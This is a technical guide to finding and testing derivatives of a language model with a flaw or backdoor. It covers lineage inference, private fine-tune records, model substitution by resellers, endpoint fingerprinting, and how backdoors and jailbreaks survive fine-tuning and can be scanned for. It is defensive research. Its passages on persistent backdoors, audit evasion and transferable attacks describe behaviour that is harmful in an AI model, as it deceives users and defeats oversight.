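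The test also fails when the witness has changed far more than the child, or when the two have changed in almost the same way, which pruning can cause. When Li and colleagues deleted 30% of the weights in every GPT-2 descendant but left the base intact, the test with one witness was right only 17.8% of the time. Quantization to 8 bits lowered accuracy only slightly once they had converted the weights back to a common format.

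### Inferring fine-tuning paths from probabilities

Both methods need the models' weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, which needs only gray-box access. The investigator supplies a question and an answer, and the model returns the probability of each token in that answer. An API that reports probabilities only for text the model generates would not be enough.

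Fine-tuning on a task makes answers from that task's training data more probable, and later descendants tend to keep some of this gain. TRACE measures the gain as the average difference in log-probability per token between two models. A true parent should differ from its child on just one task, the one used to train the child. The main version, TRACE-Edge, scores each possible parent as

score = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|),

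where δ₁ and δ₂ are the child's two largest gains over the proposed parent and δ_min is its smallest gain or largest loss.

Suppose the developers trained Q on mathematics, R on summaries and S on translation. With invented gains, the possible parents of S would score as follows:

| Proposed parent | Mathematics | Summaries | Translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0 | 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| P | +0.6 | 0 | +0.4 | 0.2 |
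| R | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.4 | 0.1 |

Q scores highest. The reverse link, with S as the parent of Q, would show a loss on translation and score −0.4. TRACE-Edge calculates these scores for every ordered pair and then uses the same algorithm as MoTHer to find the best tree.

Ogawa and colleagues tested TRACE on 25 small trees of Llama and Qwen models, giving it the root model and a list of tasks the developers might have used. They compared it with an extension of Model Provenance Testing, the black-box method of Nikolić and colleagues. The extension measures the distance between two models by how often they choose different next tokens, then builds the shortest tree connecting the models and points every link away from the root. TRACE-Set, a simpler version of TRACE, looks for a parent whose training history is one task shorter than the child's.

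| Method | Correct parents, using training examples | Using new examples of the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 83.7% | 50.0% |
| TRACE-Edge | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Model Provenance Testing extension | 62.0% | 50.7% |
| Linking every model to the root | 31.7% | 31.7% |

Someone tracing a vulnerability usually won't have the training examples, so the last column is more realistic. TRACE-Edge finds little more than half the parents there, and its lead over the black-box extension is small. On one other tree, made by full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, the extension finds 86.7% of parents with new examples and TRACE-Edge finds 50%.

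The study built undirected trees from weight distances alone instead of running the full MoTHer method, and these trees contained every true link in every test. If the root is known, each link points away from it, so kurtosis isn't needed to tell parent from child. An investigator with access to the weights therefore has little reason to use TRACE.

### When a model in the family is missing

Ogawa and colleagues assume that the investigator has every model in the tree. MoTHer also builds its tree only from the models it receives, so it cannot add a missing parent.

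The assumption that a model's parent is available is often false on a public hub. At the rate of deletion that Chen and colleagues measured, the hub would lose about 13% of its parent models in a year, although *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found only 95 inaccessible repositories, 0.2% of its total. Neither figure includes models that were never public. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) write in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that companies and laboratories hold many more models privately, and that one link between published models may hide several training steps.

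An unpublished model between Q and S would do little harm, because S would still appear as a descendant of Q. But if Q itself were missing, both MoTHer and TRACE would attach S directly to the clean base P, and S would look safe. Q could easily be missing, since its publisher may delete it after learning that it has a backdoor. The investigator can fill this gap with the copy of the flawed files saved at the start.

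If P were missing, a tree method would have to connect the siblings Q and R. Depending on their kurtosis scores, R could appear to be a descendant of Q and end up on the list by mistake.

The most dangerous gap is an unpublished model between P and its two apparent children. If the flaw arose there, R would have it too, even though R does not descend from Q. A clue would be that Q and R differ from P in a similar direction. BgGPT and MamayLM, two Gemma fine-tunes from the research institute INSAIT, are a possible case in Li and colleagues' data. The cosine similarity between their changes from the base is 0.58, compared with a median of 0.0006 across all comparisons. INSAIT may have built both from an unpublished checkpoint or trained them on similar data. Either way, if one had a flaw, the other would be worth testing.

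### Merges do not fit in a tree

MoTHer and TRACE give each model at most one parent, so they lose at least one parent of every merge. Suppose a developer averaged Q and R equally. The merged model would be 2.5 from each of P, Q and R, so distance alone would not determine where to attach it. If the algorithm attached it to P or R, its link to Q, the flawed model, would be lost.

In a small experiment, Horwitz and colleagues averaged each pair of three unrelated image models and fine-tuned the results. They identified both parents every time by comparing the fine-tunes with each possible parent's group of models. However, the parents of most real merges are much more alike.

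With one witness, Witness Overlap correctly placed merges of two siblings below their common base about 96% to 97% of the time, but it does not show which models were merged. An investigator should therefore check for merges separately, by fitting the contributions of several possible parents, before trusting a tree.

### When dates and documents are enough

For many pairs, the upload history shows which model is the parent without any calculation, because P cannot descend from Q if P's weights were on the hub first. A later upload is weaker evidence, because a company may publish a parent after its child. The 2025 atlas study bases its rules for predicting links on upload times and patterns such as duplicate models.

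Release documents can settle the order of descent within an official series. The model cards for Stable Diffusion describe how its versions descend from one another, and Horwitz and colleagues used them to check MoTHer's results. The cards show that version 1.4 is a sibling of version 1.3, but MoTHer identified it as a descendant.

However, such records are often missing. In the survey *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), only 27.9% of model publishers and 31.4% of model users had traced the lineage of a model they wanted to reuse. Both groups relied on documentation and metadata. *TensorDex* (2026), a study of model storage, warns that users often copy metadata from other repositories or edit it in ways that break the true lineage. A statement in the developer's technical report is therefore better evidence than a tag on a third party's copy.

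Release dates can exclude the flawed model's ancestors but can't separate its descendants from later siblings. If R and S both came out after the flawed model Q, only documents or the weights can show that S descends from Q and R does not.

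## Finding derivatives that no public hub lists

Even when no hub lists a derivative, some company usually has a record of how it was made, so much of the search is working out whom to ask.

### Who keeps records of private fine-tunes

Many companies fine-tune models through a hosted service. The customer picks a base model, uploads training examples and gets a model to call over the internet, often without receiving the weights. The provider has to know the base model to run the job, so it could probably list every customer model made from a flawed base with one database query, but nobody outside the provider can do that.

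A cloud catalog can split the records among several companies. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) describes one such arrangement for Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot provides the model, Fireworks AI hosts it, and Microsoft's Foundry platform manages customers' identities and billing. If K3 had a flaw, Fireworks would probably know which revision it had served, and Microsoft would know which customers had paid for it. Moonshot also documents how companies can run K3 on their own servers, in which case neither Fireworks nor Microsoft would have a record.

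| Source | Who holds the record | What the record can show | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning service | The service | Base model, customer and resulting model | Usually nothing |
| Cloud catalog | The cloud company and the model's host | Customers and the models they use | Which models the catalog offers |
| Gated downloads | The publisher | Accounts that requested access | The download count |
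| Internal model registry | The company using the model | Training runs, versions and deployments | Nothing |

A list of gated downloads is a poor guide to a model's derivatives. Many people who request access never build anything, one employee's download may supply a whole company, and anyone who got the weights from an ungated copy is missing from the list. It is mainly useful for warning people who may have the files.

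### Bills of materials for models

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, also cover AI models, CycloneDX since version 1.5 and SPDX since version 3.0. Both have fields for the information a search needs:

| Information | CycloneDX | SPDX |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A component of type "machine-learning-model" | An "AIPackage" |
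| Its parent | "ancestors", under "pedigree" | A "descendantOf" relationship |
| Its exact files | "hashes" | "verifiedUsing", with a hash |
| Its training data | "datasets", in the model card | A "trainedOn" relationship |

The parent's entry in a bill of materials can include the parent's hashes, which would identify the revision. Derivative C of the invented Heron-7B could have come from the clean March weights or the flawed April ones. If C's developer had recorded the April hashes, the investigator could have traced C to the April weights without comparing tensors.

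In both formats, a bill of materials can be valid without listing the parent model. When the parent is listed, its hashes are harder to check than the model's own. Anyone with the files can recompute the model's hashes, but no one can work out the hash of the starting file from the fine-tuned weights. Unless the developer kept that file or a training log, the entry is only a claim, like a "base_model" tag.

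Few of the model users surveyed in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* had traced a model's lineage, so few companies are likely to have complete ancestor records. A program that fills in the bill of materials from a model card would also copy the card's gaps, including any missing parent.

### How the base of Composer 2 became known

Customers may know little about a hosted model. Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model, in March 2026. *Introducing Composer 2* attributes the model's improvement to Cursor's "first continued pretraining run" but does not name the base model.

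A developer called Fynn found the base model's name within hours, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Fynn sent the Cursor editor's network traffic through a proxy, a program that can record requests. One request contained the identifier "accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Anysphere is the company behind Cursor, "kimi-k2p5" refers to Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, and "rl" probably stands for reinforcement learning. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for the previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 too.

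The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees who examined the model. Both accounts could be true, but VentureBeat's is easier to check because it includes the identifier.

Moonshot and Cursor confirmed the link on 20 March, the day after The Decoder first reported the launch. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, reproduces Moonshot's statement that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation and that Cursor used it through Fireworks under an authorized commercial partnership. Dataconomy quotes Lee Robinson of Cursor as writing that about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi in the launch post.

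Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a fuller account. Cursor compared several possible bases, chose Kimi K2.5, continued its pretraining mostly on code, and then used reinforcement learning that updated all the parameters. It also added layers that speed up text generation and trained them from scratch, so they contain no Kimi weights. Rush also names the base in *A technical report on Composer 2*, a post on Cursor's site.

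Despite Robinson's figure, Composer 2 could have more than a quarter of Kimi's flaws, because its training started from the complete Kimi weights. A backdoor might survive extensive code training if its trigger never appeared in the training data. Cursor's extra training is therefore a reason to test Composer 2 for a Kimi flaw instead of assuming that the flaw is gone.

Cursor named Kimi K2.5 as the base when it announced Composer 2.5. On its product page, Cursor says that both versions started from the same checkpoint and that 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 went into additional training. A flaw in that checkpoint could therefore have reached both. Cursor says it is also training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. If so, that model would have no Kimi weights.

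Before the public knew which model Composer 2 was built on, three companies knew or could have looked it up. Cursor had chosen the base model, Fireworks AI had hosted the training, and Moonshot had a commercial arrangement covering the base model's use. Fireworks now names Kimi as the base on its site. An investigator tracing a flaw in Kimi K2.5 could have asked Fireworks to warn every customer whose model was built on it, even if Fireworks would not disclose the customers' names.

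An identifier in network traffic is a useful lead, but an operator can keep an old name after replacing the weights or choose a misleading one. Composer 2 is a well-supported case because the companies confirmed the link. The editor's system prompt would have made the link harder to find by comparing outputs.

### When an API serves a different model

A company's records can also be wrong because its supplier has replaced the model without telling the company. The company may then list a clean model while its requests go to a flawed one.

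In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they get it. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, so an investigator might find nobody to ask for records. Four services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

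A test with the output-fingerprinting tool LLMmap covered eight models on each of three services, 24 endpoints in all. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but less closely than the official version did.

Four of the 11 endpoints matched small open models from other companies. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, one sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, and one sold as DeepSeek-Chat resembled Gemma-2-9B. If these matches are correct, a flaw in Qwen2.5-7B could reach customers who think they are using an OpenAI model. The other seven endpoints matched another model from the same developer, sometimes a newer one.

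Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on six endpoints whose real models they knew. Three served the model they claimed to serve, and three served a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the correctly labeled endpoints 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. For Model Equality Testing, another output-based method, these rates were 4.67% and 18.67%.

LLMmap did much worse in a later comparison by Fang, Feng and colleagues (*KBF*, 2026), wrongly flagging five of 16 honest endpoints, and 19 of 30 when the researchers varied settings such as system prompts and retrieval. At the lower error rate, seven or eight of the 24 endpoints that Zhang and colleagues tested would have failed even if every reseller had been honest. Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had to adapt LLMmap to newer models, so they may have overstated its error rate. Still, the 45.83% is better read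 as the share of endpoints that need another check, since some of them may not serve a substitute.

A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee normal behavior either. All three services passed the fingerprint test for Gemini-2.5-flash, yet the model's accuracy on medical questions fell from 83.82% on the official API to about 37% on theirs. Zhang and colleagues could not determine why. A flaw test may therefore give different results on the official API and on a reseller's version of the same model.

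*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists ways a dishonest provider could evade an audit. The provider could serve a quantized copy, substitute another model for only some requests, or recognize benchmark questions and send them to the real model. According to Zhang and colleagues, the study also evaluates trusted execution environments, secure hardware that could help verify which model is running. That approach needs the provider's cooperation.

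### Auditing an endpoint with obscure facts

KBF (Knowledge Boundary as Fingerprint) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, which the model answers the same way every time, sometimes wrongly, while other models often answer differently. Easy questions are less useful because most models answer them alike, as are very obscure ones because a model's answers change from one attempt to the next. In a test with four models, each model repeated its own answers 84% to 93% of the time, and the others gave the same answers 44% to 79% of the time.

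The method, which Fang and colleagues published in May 2026 and later extended, works as follows:

1. Ask the official model to propose obscure numerical facts, such as boiling points or the release years of programming languages.
2. Turn them into questions, ask each one several times under different settings, and keep those with consistent answers. Usually, also discard questions that a cheap model answers the same way.
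3. Ask the official model the remaining questions again and count how often it disagrees with its earlier answers.
4. Ask the suspect endpoint the same questions. Flag it if it disagrees significantly more often than the official model's own variation could explain.

One question asks for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, a chemical reagent. The official model's answer was 126 °C, and any answer within three degrees counts as a match.

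The calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows how the last two steps work. The model had 224 questions and disagreed with itself on 1.3% of them, or three. Because three is a small number, the true rate could be higher, so KBF uses the upper end of a 99% confidence bound, about 4.4%. It then calculates

P(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(224, 0.044),

the probability that an honest endpoint at that rate would disagree on k or more questions. The probability is about 7% for k = 15 and 4% for k = 16. With a limit of 5%, KBF flags an endpoint that disagrees on at least 16 questions. One reseller's version of Sonnet disagreed on 5.4% of them (12) and passed, while another disagreed on 13.4% (30) and failed.

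| Endpoint tested | Flagged |
|---|---|
| A cheaper or similarly priced model in place of the advertised one | 155 of 155 |
| A more expensive model in place of the advertised one | 72 of 85 |
| The advertised model, original 16 endpoints | 0 of 16 |
| The advertised model, 28 endpoints in September 2026 | 0 of 28 |
| The advertised model with added prompts or retrieved text | 2 of 80 |
| A quantized copy of the advertised model | 0 of 9 |

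KBF outperformed the methods that Fang and colleagues compared it with, but these results come from its own developers. It produced no false positives in 44 ordinary retests, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 7%, and 15 models appear in both sets. KBF missed the 13 substitutions because a stronger model can reproduce most of the facts that a weaker one can.

KBF can also detect an endpoint that substitutes another model for only some requests. In simulations with two rounds of questions, it detected 95% of cases once a cheap substitute handled 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the models. Substitutes of similar quality had to handle 22% to 55%.

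In a field test of 11 reselling platforms, KBF flagged 12 of 42 endpoints. Ten of the 12 were advertised as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models in the test. Seven platforms sold Opus at two prices. KBF flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive one on one. This pattern is consistent with resellers saving money by substituting cheaper models, but Fang and colleagues treat a flag only as a sign of inconsistency. An official model can also change after the auditor has collected its answers. When Fang and colleagues retested GLM-5 about six months later, its rate of disagreement with its earlier answers had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%.

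KBF's main limitation for tracing a flaw is that it tests whether an endpoint serves the model it claims to serve, not what that model was derived from. An investigator could run the flawed model as the reference and look for unlabelled endpoints that give the same answers. A pass would suggest that the endpoint serves the flawed model or a quantized copy, though a stronger unrelated model might also pass. An endpoint that fails could still have the flaw, because fine-tuning may change a model's answers to obscure questions without removing the flaw. Fang and colleagues cite concurrent work that uses shared wrong answers to study how models are related, which is closer to what a search for derivatives needs.

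### Models inside apps and on open servers

A model that runs on a phone is stored there, so an investigator may be able to extract it. An Android app is a compressed archive, which the investigator can unpack and search for model files by extension. Because developers can rename files, the investigator can also search for the identifying bytes that many model formats contain. The investigator then compares each file's hash with those of known copies of the flawed model.

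Developers often convert or quantize a model before putting it in an app, which changes the file's hash. Files without a matching hash therefore still need their tokenizers and weights compared with those of the base model.

Unpacking misses models that the app downloads after installation. The investigator has to run the app and check its storage to find those. An encrypted model is harder to get, but the app must decrypt it before use, so the weights may be readable in memory. An app that sends its requests to a remote server contains no model, but its network traffic may still reveal which model it uses, as Cursor's did.

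A survey of apps gives a minimum count, because unpacking an app can miss a model that is hidden, downloaded after installation or called remotely. If an investigator unpacks 10,000 apps and finds the flawed model in 40, those 40 are confirmed cases, but some of the other 9,960 may also use it. The count also depends on which app stores, countries and versions the survey covers.

Companies that run open models on their own servers sometimes leave them reachable from the internet. Common serving programs list their available models on request. Ollama, which people often use to run models on their own computers, gives each model's name and a hash. In vLLM, the entry for an adapter can also name its base model. A scanner can send this request to every public address on the program's usual port and search the replies for the flawed model, without sending any prompts.

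Zhang and colleagues cite an internet-wide measurement by Hou and colleagues of how common public model servers are, how their operators configure them and what security risks they create. Such a scan can find self-hosted models that no platform has on record. But it misses servers behind a firewall or login, on an unusual port, or with a changed model name, and these probably include most well-run company systems. Repeated scans may count one server several times if its address changes. A model listed on a server may not be in use, and some servers may be fakes that researchers set up to attract attackers.

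### Searching from the developer's side and the deployer's side

The developer of the flawed model can look for unlisted derivatives by warning its licensees, hosting partners and registered downloaders, who can then warn their own customers. This can reach people who don't know they use the model. In the Composer 2 case, a warning about Kimi K2.5 could have gone from Moonshot to Fireworks, from Fireworks to Cursor, and from Cursor to its customers. Until Composer 2's base became public knowledge, a customer's software inventory would probably have listed only "Composer 2", with nothing to connect it to Kimi.

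The outward search fails when nobody kept a record. If a company downloads open weights and fine-tunes them on its own servers, the developer may see only one more download. The company itself can find the model by searching for

- the hashes of the flawed files, on disks, in backups and in container images (packaged copies of software and the files it needs),
- the base's name, in adapter configurations, training logs and the code that loads models,
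- the base's name or hashes, in its model registry and bills of materials.

The company should include old servers and finished experiments in its search, since a model that nobody maintains may still be answering requests. The hash search will miss fine-tunes whose original files are gone, so the company needs to find those by comparing weights.

For models that it buys as a service, the company can only ask the supplier which base and revision it uses and whether it will announce changes. The company can check the answer by auditing the endpoint if there is an official version to compare it with. If an anonymous reseller supplies the model, the developer's warning may never reach the company, and the company's inventory will list the model under whatever name the reseller advertised. In that case, switching to a supplier that documents its models may be easier than finding out which model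 the old one was serving.

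## Testing a candidate for the flaw itself

A confirmed descendant of the flawed model may no longer have the flaw, but further training doesn't show that the flaw is gone, so the investigator has to test for it directly. Chang and colleagues point out that neither a new publisher's name nor further training shows that a model is independent of its parent.

### The test and its controls

The investigator runs the same test on four models:

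1. The exact flawed revision. If the test does not reproduce the flaw here, a clean result on any other model means nothing.
2. An unrelated model of similar size and ability, to show how often the test gives a positive result for reasons other than descent.
3. The repaired revision, or the last clean one. It should differ from the flawed revision in little except the flaw.
4. The candidate, with its own prompt template, system prompt and sampling settings.

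If the flaw is a backdoor, testers should also run each model on the same prompts without the trigger and with a phrase that only resembles it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, used both controls to check whether a backdoor's trigger itself caused a model to switch from English to German.

Suppose an investigator tests derivative C of the invented Heron-7B with 300 prompts of each kind. These counts, also invented, show how many answers contained the attacker's text:

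| Model | Trigger | Similar phrase | No trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron-7B, April (flawed) | 291 | 4 | 0 |
| Heron-7B, June (repaired) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated model | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Derivative C | 114 | 2 | 0 |

C responds to 38% of the triggered prompts and almost none of the others, so it has a weakened form of the backdoor. If the unrelated model had also responded to about 110 of the triggered prompts, the phrase would probably be exploiting a weakness that many models share. *ToxScreen* (2026), which describes a scanner tested on six instruction-tuned models, found such cases, in which words that often produced harmful answers were general jailbreaks rather than planted triggers.

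Whether a flaw appears at all can depend on the prompt template. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors planted during pretraining rarely worked at first, because the model had not yet learned the chat format used in deployment. After ordinary chat training taught it the format, the success rate for one trigger in a 4-billion-parameter model reached 92.0%, and it was 92.7% after two more stages of training. Testing only the pretrained base would have found little. For a flaw like this, the investigator should give a copy of the flawed base some chat training and use the trained copy as the reference.

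Some candidates have no published template. Chen and colleagues dropped 25 of the 100 popular fine-tuning links they wanted to test because the parent or child lacked a template. An investigator can try the parent's template and a plain prompt instead, and should record which one produced the result.

### How many trials to run

If a flaw appears in a share p of trials, the chance of missing it in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that must be no more than 0.05, so

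n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For a flaw that appears 5% of the time, this gives 58.4, so the tester needs 59 trials.

| How often the flaw appears | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it | Trials for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The same formula gives an upper bound on the true rate when a test produces no hits. After 300 trials without a hit, the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. At a rate just under 1%, a service that handled a million similar requests a day could still show the flaw almost 10,000 times a day.

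These figures assume independent trials. Asking one question 300 times measures the flaw only for that question, and if the model always picks its most probable token, all 300 answers will normally be identical. A better test uses 300 different prompts that cover the conditions in the disclosure.

Published success rates may also count several attempts as one. The 92.0% in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* is a "Pass@32" score, which normally means that at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance, the rate per attempt would be 7.6%. For a rarer trigger, the study reports 13.1% after the same stage of training, which is about 0.4% per attempt on the same assumption. A tester would then need nearly 700 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor at least once.

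When unaffected models sometimes produce the same answer, a single hit doesn't show that a candidate has the flaw. If they do so 1% of the time, an unaffected candidate has a 45% chance of producing at least one hit in 59 trials. The tester then has to compare the candidate's hit rate with that of an unaffected model. Detecting a difference between 30% and 20% with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 290 prompts per model.

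With hundreds of candidates, an investigator can stop testing early on those that clearly show the flaw and run the full 300 trials only on those that seem free of it.

### How fine-tuning changes general weaknesses

Chen and colleagues measured how risks changed across the remaining 75 fine-tuning links. They gave each parent and child 520 jailbreak cases, 4,900 prompt-injection cases and 10,000 passages to test for hallucination. The table shows the median change in each rate from parent to child, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the reported range in brackets.

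| Kind of fine-tuning | Links | Hallucination | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full supervised | 19 | −0.06 (−0.21 to 0.07) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.36) | +0.22 (0.16 to 0.36) |
| Adapter-style | 16 | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.00) | −0.04 (−0.09 to 0.01) | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.03) |
| Other or unclear | 40 | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.11 |

Adapter-style tuning left all three risks nearly unchanged, apart from a few outliers in prompt injection. Full supervised tuning consistently made prompt injection more successful, perhaps because a model trained to follow instructions also follows those hidden in a text. It had no consistent effect on jailbreaks. The paper nevertheless warns developers that full tuning often increases jailbreak risk, which the median does not support.

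The hallucination column has the same problem as the paper's merge results, because the formula counts faithful passages. If Chen and colleagues calculated the rate as written, the −0.06 for full supervised tuning means hallucination increased.

The results suggest that an adapter will probably keep a general weakness of its base, while full fine-tunes need individual tests. But the experiment compared overall rates. A parent and child could both fail 30% of jailbreak cases but fail on different ones, so the child might not have the particular weakness in the disclosure.

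The increase in prompt injection also shows why the repaired revision is a necessary control. A full fine-tune may fail an injection test because of its own training, even if its parent was sound. Fine-tuning the repaired revision in the same way would separate the effect of that training from an inherited flaw, but few investigators will have the training data.

Chen and colleagues tested mostly single steps between popular models. They also checked six longer chains and report that the same patterns held in most cases.

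### What quantization changes

The quantization experiment covered only four families, each with a base model and copies at 8, 4 and 2 bits. Two of the bases were Sailor chat models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters. The other two had 7 and 8 billion.

Most 8-bit and 4-bit copies had risks similar to their base model's. Hallucination generally increased at lower precision, especially in the Sailor models, though the problem with the formula applies here too. The larger models changed little.

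The paper contradicts itself about 2-bit copies. Its introduction says that low-bit quantization tends to increase jailbreaks, "especially at 2-bit", but its detailed findings describe a sudden drop in both jailbreaks and prompt injection at 2 bits, again mainly in the Sailor models. The detailed findings are more reliable because they describe the plotted results.

The drop may not mean that the 2-bit models were safer. Severe rounding can damage a small model so much that it can't answer any request coherently, harmful or not. The tester should also ask ordinary questions and treat a clean result as inconclusive if the model fails those too.

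Four families are too few to predict what will happen to a particular flaw, and quantization alone could change what Perplexity's retrained R1 censored. A quantized copy should therefore be tested separately, at the precision people run.

### Whether backdoors survive further training

Chang and colleagues cite two studies showing that backdoors can survive further training. In 2020, Kurita and colleagues altered pretrained weights so that a backdoor survived fine-tuning. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors that persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs meant to provoke bad behavior.

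In recent results, how well a backdoor survives fine-tuning depends heavily on how the attacker planted it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning, while one designed to last kept more than 99%.

Even a weakened backdoor may be easy to find with the right trigger. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated news-classification task. At that rate, six triggered prompts would usually be enough to reveal it. Without the trigger, the model looked normal, with 91.55% accuracy on the new task compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base.

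Clean training data that resembles the poisoned data does not guarantee a repair either. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes two Qwen2.5 models whose backdoors survived extensive fine-tuning on clean examples from the original kind of task.

Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on poisoned examples until the language-switching backdoor worked almost every time, then continued ordinary pretraining for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data. In one version, the rate fell faster than in another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. An investigator therefore can't assume that a certain amount of clean training has removed a backdoor. The study did not test whether its backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

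### Attacks that transfer from parent to child

If the flaw is a jailbreak, the investigator can prepare attack prompts on the flawed base and try them on each candidate. *One Leak Away* did this with several pretrained models and five fine-tunes of each. Prompts prepared on a fine-tune's own parent worked significantly better than prompts prepared on unrelated models. A prompt counted as a success only if it worked on both the parent and the child. In a tracing test, the same rule would also exclude prompts that never reproduced the flaw.

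*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports a similar result for image models, based on more than 20,000 comparisons. Attacks built from only the shared base's weights worked significantly better than attacks that relied on querying the target, and nearly as well as attacks with full access to it. An investigator can therefore test a private fine-tune without seeing its weights, if its owner permits the test.

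Prompts prepared on an unrelated model are a useful control. If they work on the candidate as well as prompts prepared on the flawed base do, the candidate's weakness may not come from that base. If neither set works, prompts adapted to the candidate might still work.

### Memorized data after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually makes some of the base's memorized data harder to extract. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) tested code models before and after fine-tuning for three epochs (complete passes through the new training data). About 30% of the samples extractable from the base models were no longer extractable afterward. More training did not consistently reduce extraction further. For StarCoder2-3B, exact matches rose from 8.7% after the first epoch to 10% after the second, then stayed stable.

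An average can be misleading because how much memorized data survives fine-tuning depends on the kind of data. StarCoder2-3B had memorized 68.55% of the software licenses in the test, and fine-tuning reduced this to 6.45%, but other kinds of content were much more persistent. If a disclosure concerns phone numbers, the investigator should test for those phone numbers, because a drop in memorized licenses is little evidence that the phone numbers are gone.

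Fine-tuning can also have the opposite effect. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that fine-tuning on ordinary data could make personal information from pretraining extractable. A derivative may therefore leak a record that its parent did not leak in the same test. The study recommends that privacy audits cover a model's whole training history.

### Scanning for an unknown trigger

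A disclosure may report a backdoor without identifying its trigger. The investigator can then try a scanner, a program that looks for signs of a backdoor or for the trigger itself.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for open weights that relies on three signs:

- The model pays attention to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less varied.
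- Prompting the model with markers from its chat template can make it repeat fragments of the poisoned training examples, sometimes including the trigger.
- Parts of the trigger, or slightly altered versions, often activate the backdoor too.

The scanner extracts memorized text, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they show these signs. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports a low false-positive rate. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed answer. Insecure code can take many forms, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models with backdoors that made them write such code.

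*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) proposes a method that does not depend on memorized text. It trains a clean reference model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behavior but not the hidden one. The method then runs both models on a broad set of new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ.

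In one test, the researchers trained a model to quote Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered the behavior scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while near misses scored 3.7. Across eight backdoored models, the ranking scored between 0.40 and 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. But the 518 groups of test prompts included a few that the researchers had specified because they were close to the triggers, so a set without them might reveal less.

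Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, presents a scanner that reads only the weights, without running the model. It ranked part of the trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoors, though with so few cases the true success rate could be as low as 81%. The two models tested each had fewer than half a billion parameters. Khilar also reports that an attacker can exploit scanning rules that depend on the size of the weights.

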